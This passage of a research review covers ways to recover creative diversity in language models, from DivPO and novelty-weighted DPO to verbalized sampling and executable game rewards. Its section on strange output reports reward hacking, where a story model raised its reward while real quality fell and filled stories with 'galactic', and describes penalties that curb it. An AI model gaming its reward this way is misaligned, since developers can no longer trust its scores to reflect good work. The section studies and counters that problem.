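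Stories are a harder test. The trained models supplied lists of keywords for a given title, and the original Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story:

| Model that chose the keywords | Distinct words in the stories | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
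| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

A moderate setting increased variety a fair amount and lowered the score slightly. But stories can share a plot and still use different words, so the counts are weak evidence of whether the ideas differed.

DivPO works against typicality bias by favouring less predictable answers among those that score above a quality threshold. It does much less about the preference for feasible ideas. If the reward model learned from raters who favoured feasible ideas, it may score an original idea too low to qualify.

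### Giving novel winners more weight

John Joon Young Chung and colleagues proposed a different change in 2025. As Ismayilzada and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a score for how much the preferred answer differs from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Their own method extends the multiplier to

weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

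where the developer sets each λ and all four scores describe the preferred answer.

Giving more weight in training to comparisons that the novel idea wins can offset a moderate preference among raters for feasible or familiar ideas, but not a unanimous one. Suppose 40 of 100 raters prefer a novel idea to a conventional one, and each comparison has a weight of 0.9 if the novel idea wins and 0.3 if the conventional one does. The novel idea's wins then count for 36 and its losses for 18, so the model trains as though two thirds of raters had preferred it. If all 100 raters had rejected the novel idea, there would be no wins to multiply, so no choice of weights could help.

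The weighted models did better on the automated measures than the model trained with ordinary DPO. The comparison is partly circular because Ismayilzada and colleagues used the same measures of novelty, variety and surprise as both weights and tests. Their novelty score measures how far apart in meaning a text's words are, relative to the average for that prompt, so it could miss an original idea expressed in ordinary words or reward an old idea expressed in odd ones.

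People also compared the models, but only on one sentence-completion task with four prompts. The 320 comparisons paired five weighted models with four others, about 16 per pairing. The model weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four others, but 16 comparisons are too few to distinguish a 70% win rate from chance.

### Keeping the base model's range of ideas

Better preference data can't restore variety that a model lost during supervised fine-tuning, which is where Olmo's Think model lost most of it. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attribute such losses to the example answers used in fine-tuning, which cover fewer subjects than the base model's training text. Imitating them teaches the model to choose from the same narrow range.

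One proposed remedy separates choosing the content of an answer from writing the answer. During the base model's training, each document begins with short labels for its content, such as "family relationships" for the topic and "departure" for the action. Fine-tuning examples also include labels, but the training program ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model therefore learns how to write a good answer for given labels without directly learning which labels the example answers favour. Given a new request, it first generates labels and then writes an answer to fit them.

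For stories, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the fine-tuned model and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. In ordinary models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the gap generally widened with model size, because larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones.

Annotation-based training doesn't correct any of the three rating errors. It may limit the damage if the model would otherwise learn to give only a few typical example answers, but later preference training could narrow the range of answers again unless developers protected the labels there too. It also requires labels from the start of training, so developers can't add it to a finished model.

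*CreativeInstruct* leaves the base model's training unchanged. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) instead fine-tune a model to insert a marker that makes the next passage more like a base model's writing. Annotators rated this model's stories as more creative than the ordinary assistant's in 70.3% of cases.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

People who can't retrain a model can still change their prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who estimated typicality bias from HelpSteer, propose "verbalized sampling", in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of a single joke.

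The reasoning is that a model with mode collapse gives its most typical response to any request, and which response is most typical depends on the request. If the user asks for one joke, the model gives the best-known joke, but if the user asks for a list of jokes with probabilities, it gives a list that reflects how common different jokes were in the base model's training text. The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, but they can be fairly accurate. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for naming each American state, the averages over ten attempts were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

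In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests, and that human evaluators scored the results 25.7% higher. When asked directly for a story about a bear, a model began three stories with an old bear ambling through a forest or the morning mist. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a bear who worked as a tax accountant in Seattle. Longer lists of answers lowered the quality, so the researchers asked for a few at a time.

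More capable models benefited more from the method, which may help explain why a small model's stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* didn't become less predictable when it was asked for improbable ones. Asking for a list may not be enough on its own. Springer and colleagues tested a related request for several different stories, without probabilities, which increased variety but didn't close the gap with base models.

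Verbalized sampling undoes some of the effect of typicality bias on a trained model, but it does not change how raters judge ideas. It is also meant to recover the base model's distribution, in which common ideas are still common. Someone then has to choose from the list of ideas it produces, and may well pick the most practical one.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Raters would have less reason to favour familiar ideas if they had better evidence about which new ones will succeed. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to supply such evidence by predicting which of two methods won on more benchmarks. The pairs of methods came from conference papers that had compared them experimentally.

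"Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models" describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas will perform better on benchmarks. The system uses a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs of ideas, and it can read summaries of earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and the other models tested did about as well as guessing, even with the summaries. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

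Twenty-five language technology researchers predicted the winning method in 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each pair. Their majority votes were right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the model was right on 29 (64.4%). Chance could explain this difference, which is about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Still, the experts' result suggests that they had little idea which method would win. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

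Wen and colleagues checked whether the model was predicting winners for bad reasons. Its accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method had won. This matters because authors usually publish methods that beat earlier ones, so a model could have scored well just by picking the newer method. The model had a slight bias towards longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods hardly affected its accuracy, so it didn't seem to rely on prestige.

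In an earlier version of the system, GPT-4.1 had only the abstracts of earlier papers and tended to favour older ideas, which is close to a bias against novelty. It was right on 38.8% of 600 pairs. (An answer that changed with the order of the methods counted as wrong, so scores could fall below 50%.) Using summaries of the full papers reduced the bias and raised accuracy to 53.0%.

The trained model was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated research. This lower figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy on new proposals, because published papers leave out most ideas that failed. Forecasts this accurate could still help correct reviewers who assume every proposed method will work. They can't correct mistaken judgments of novelty, since a copied method may work very well.

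### Rewards from trying the idea out

A developer can avoid relying on forecasts by implementing the idea and rewarding the result. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a reward into *CreativeGame*, a system that repeatedly redesigns simple browser games. They wanted to rely less on model judges, which tended to give every game 7 out of 10 and could reward games that only "sound creative".

Most of the reward depends on whether a game's rules are new or changed and whether the program implements the planned rules. A model judge's creativity score adds at most 0.15 of a possible 0.90. A game that changes only the appearance loses points, and a failed test run halves the whole reward.

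Halving is a fairly mild penalty. A game that doesn't run but gets full marks for everything else would earn 0.80, or 0.40 after the penalty. A working game that implemented its plan but changed no rules would earn only about 0.2. The broken game would still earn more unless it also failed a separate playability check, which cuts the reward to a quarter.

This kind of reward avoids mistaken judgments of novelty better than a judge does, because the program compares a game's rules with an archive of 774 earlier ones. But checking a browser game takes moments, while carrying out a research proposal can take a person weeks. Automated systems are faster, but if ideas beyond their abilities earned nothing, the reward would itself strongly favor feasible ideas.

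### Strange output and how to prevent it

The main objection to rewarding novelty is that nonsense, such as a string of random words, is also highly surprising. Zephyr's fine-tuned judge usually picked scrambled stories as "more creative" than intact ones. Another risk is unsafe or toxic text. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their creativity-trained models were more likely to produce it, even when the prompt hadn't asked for any. Their data included tests of malicious creativity, so novelty may not have been the cause.

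In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without writing better. They trained a model to write stories, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

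The experiment shows that long training can exploit an imperfect reward, and automated novelty scores are imperfect. It doesn't show that rewarding novelty causes more hacking than rewarding what people like, because the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories and had no separate term for novelty.

Baldo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model checked a sample of stories for undesirable patterns that the reward seemed to encourage, and could add a penalty for one of them. A third model checked each new story for those patterns. With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Penalizing a repeated theme also protects variety, but only if the second model detects the repetition.

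Another safeguard is to multiply novelty and quality scores instead of adding them. For example, a string of nonsense might score 1.0 for novelty and 0.05 for quality, while a sensible but ordinary answer scores 0.3 and 0.7. Adding the scores ranks the nonsense slightly higher (1.05 to 1.00), but multiplying them ranks it much lower (0.05 to 0.21).

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write a short piece of guidance for each prompt and leaves the model that answers unchanged. The reward for the guidance is a product of scores, so it is high only if the answers are good, different from one another and different from what the answering model would usually write. With this method, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers per prompt were novel, good and distinct, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that trained the answering model directly.

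"Novel" here means new for that model. An answer could pass the test by reinventing a method from a 2023 paper, so the product filters out nonsense but not ideas that are wrongly taken to be new.

The quality score can also bring back the bias that the novelty score was meant to offset. The quality score usually comes from a reward model trained on people's general preferences, which may favour predictable text or feasible ideas. A strict quality threshold then rejects some original ideas along with the nonsense, and loosening it lets in more of both.
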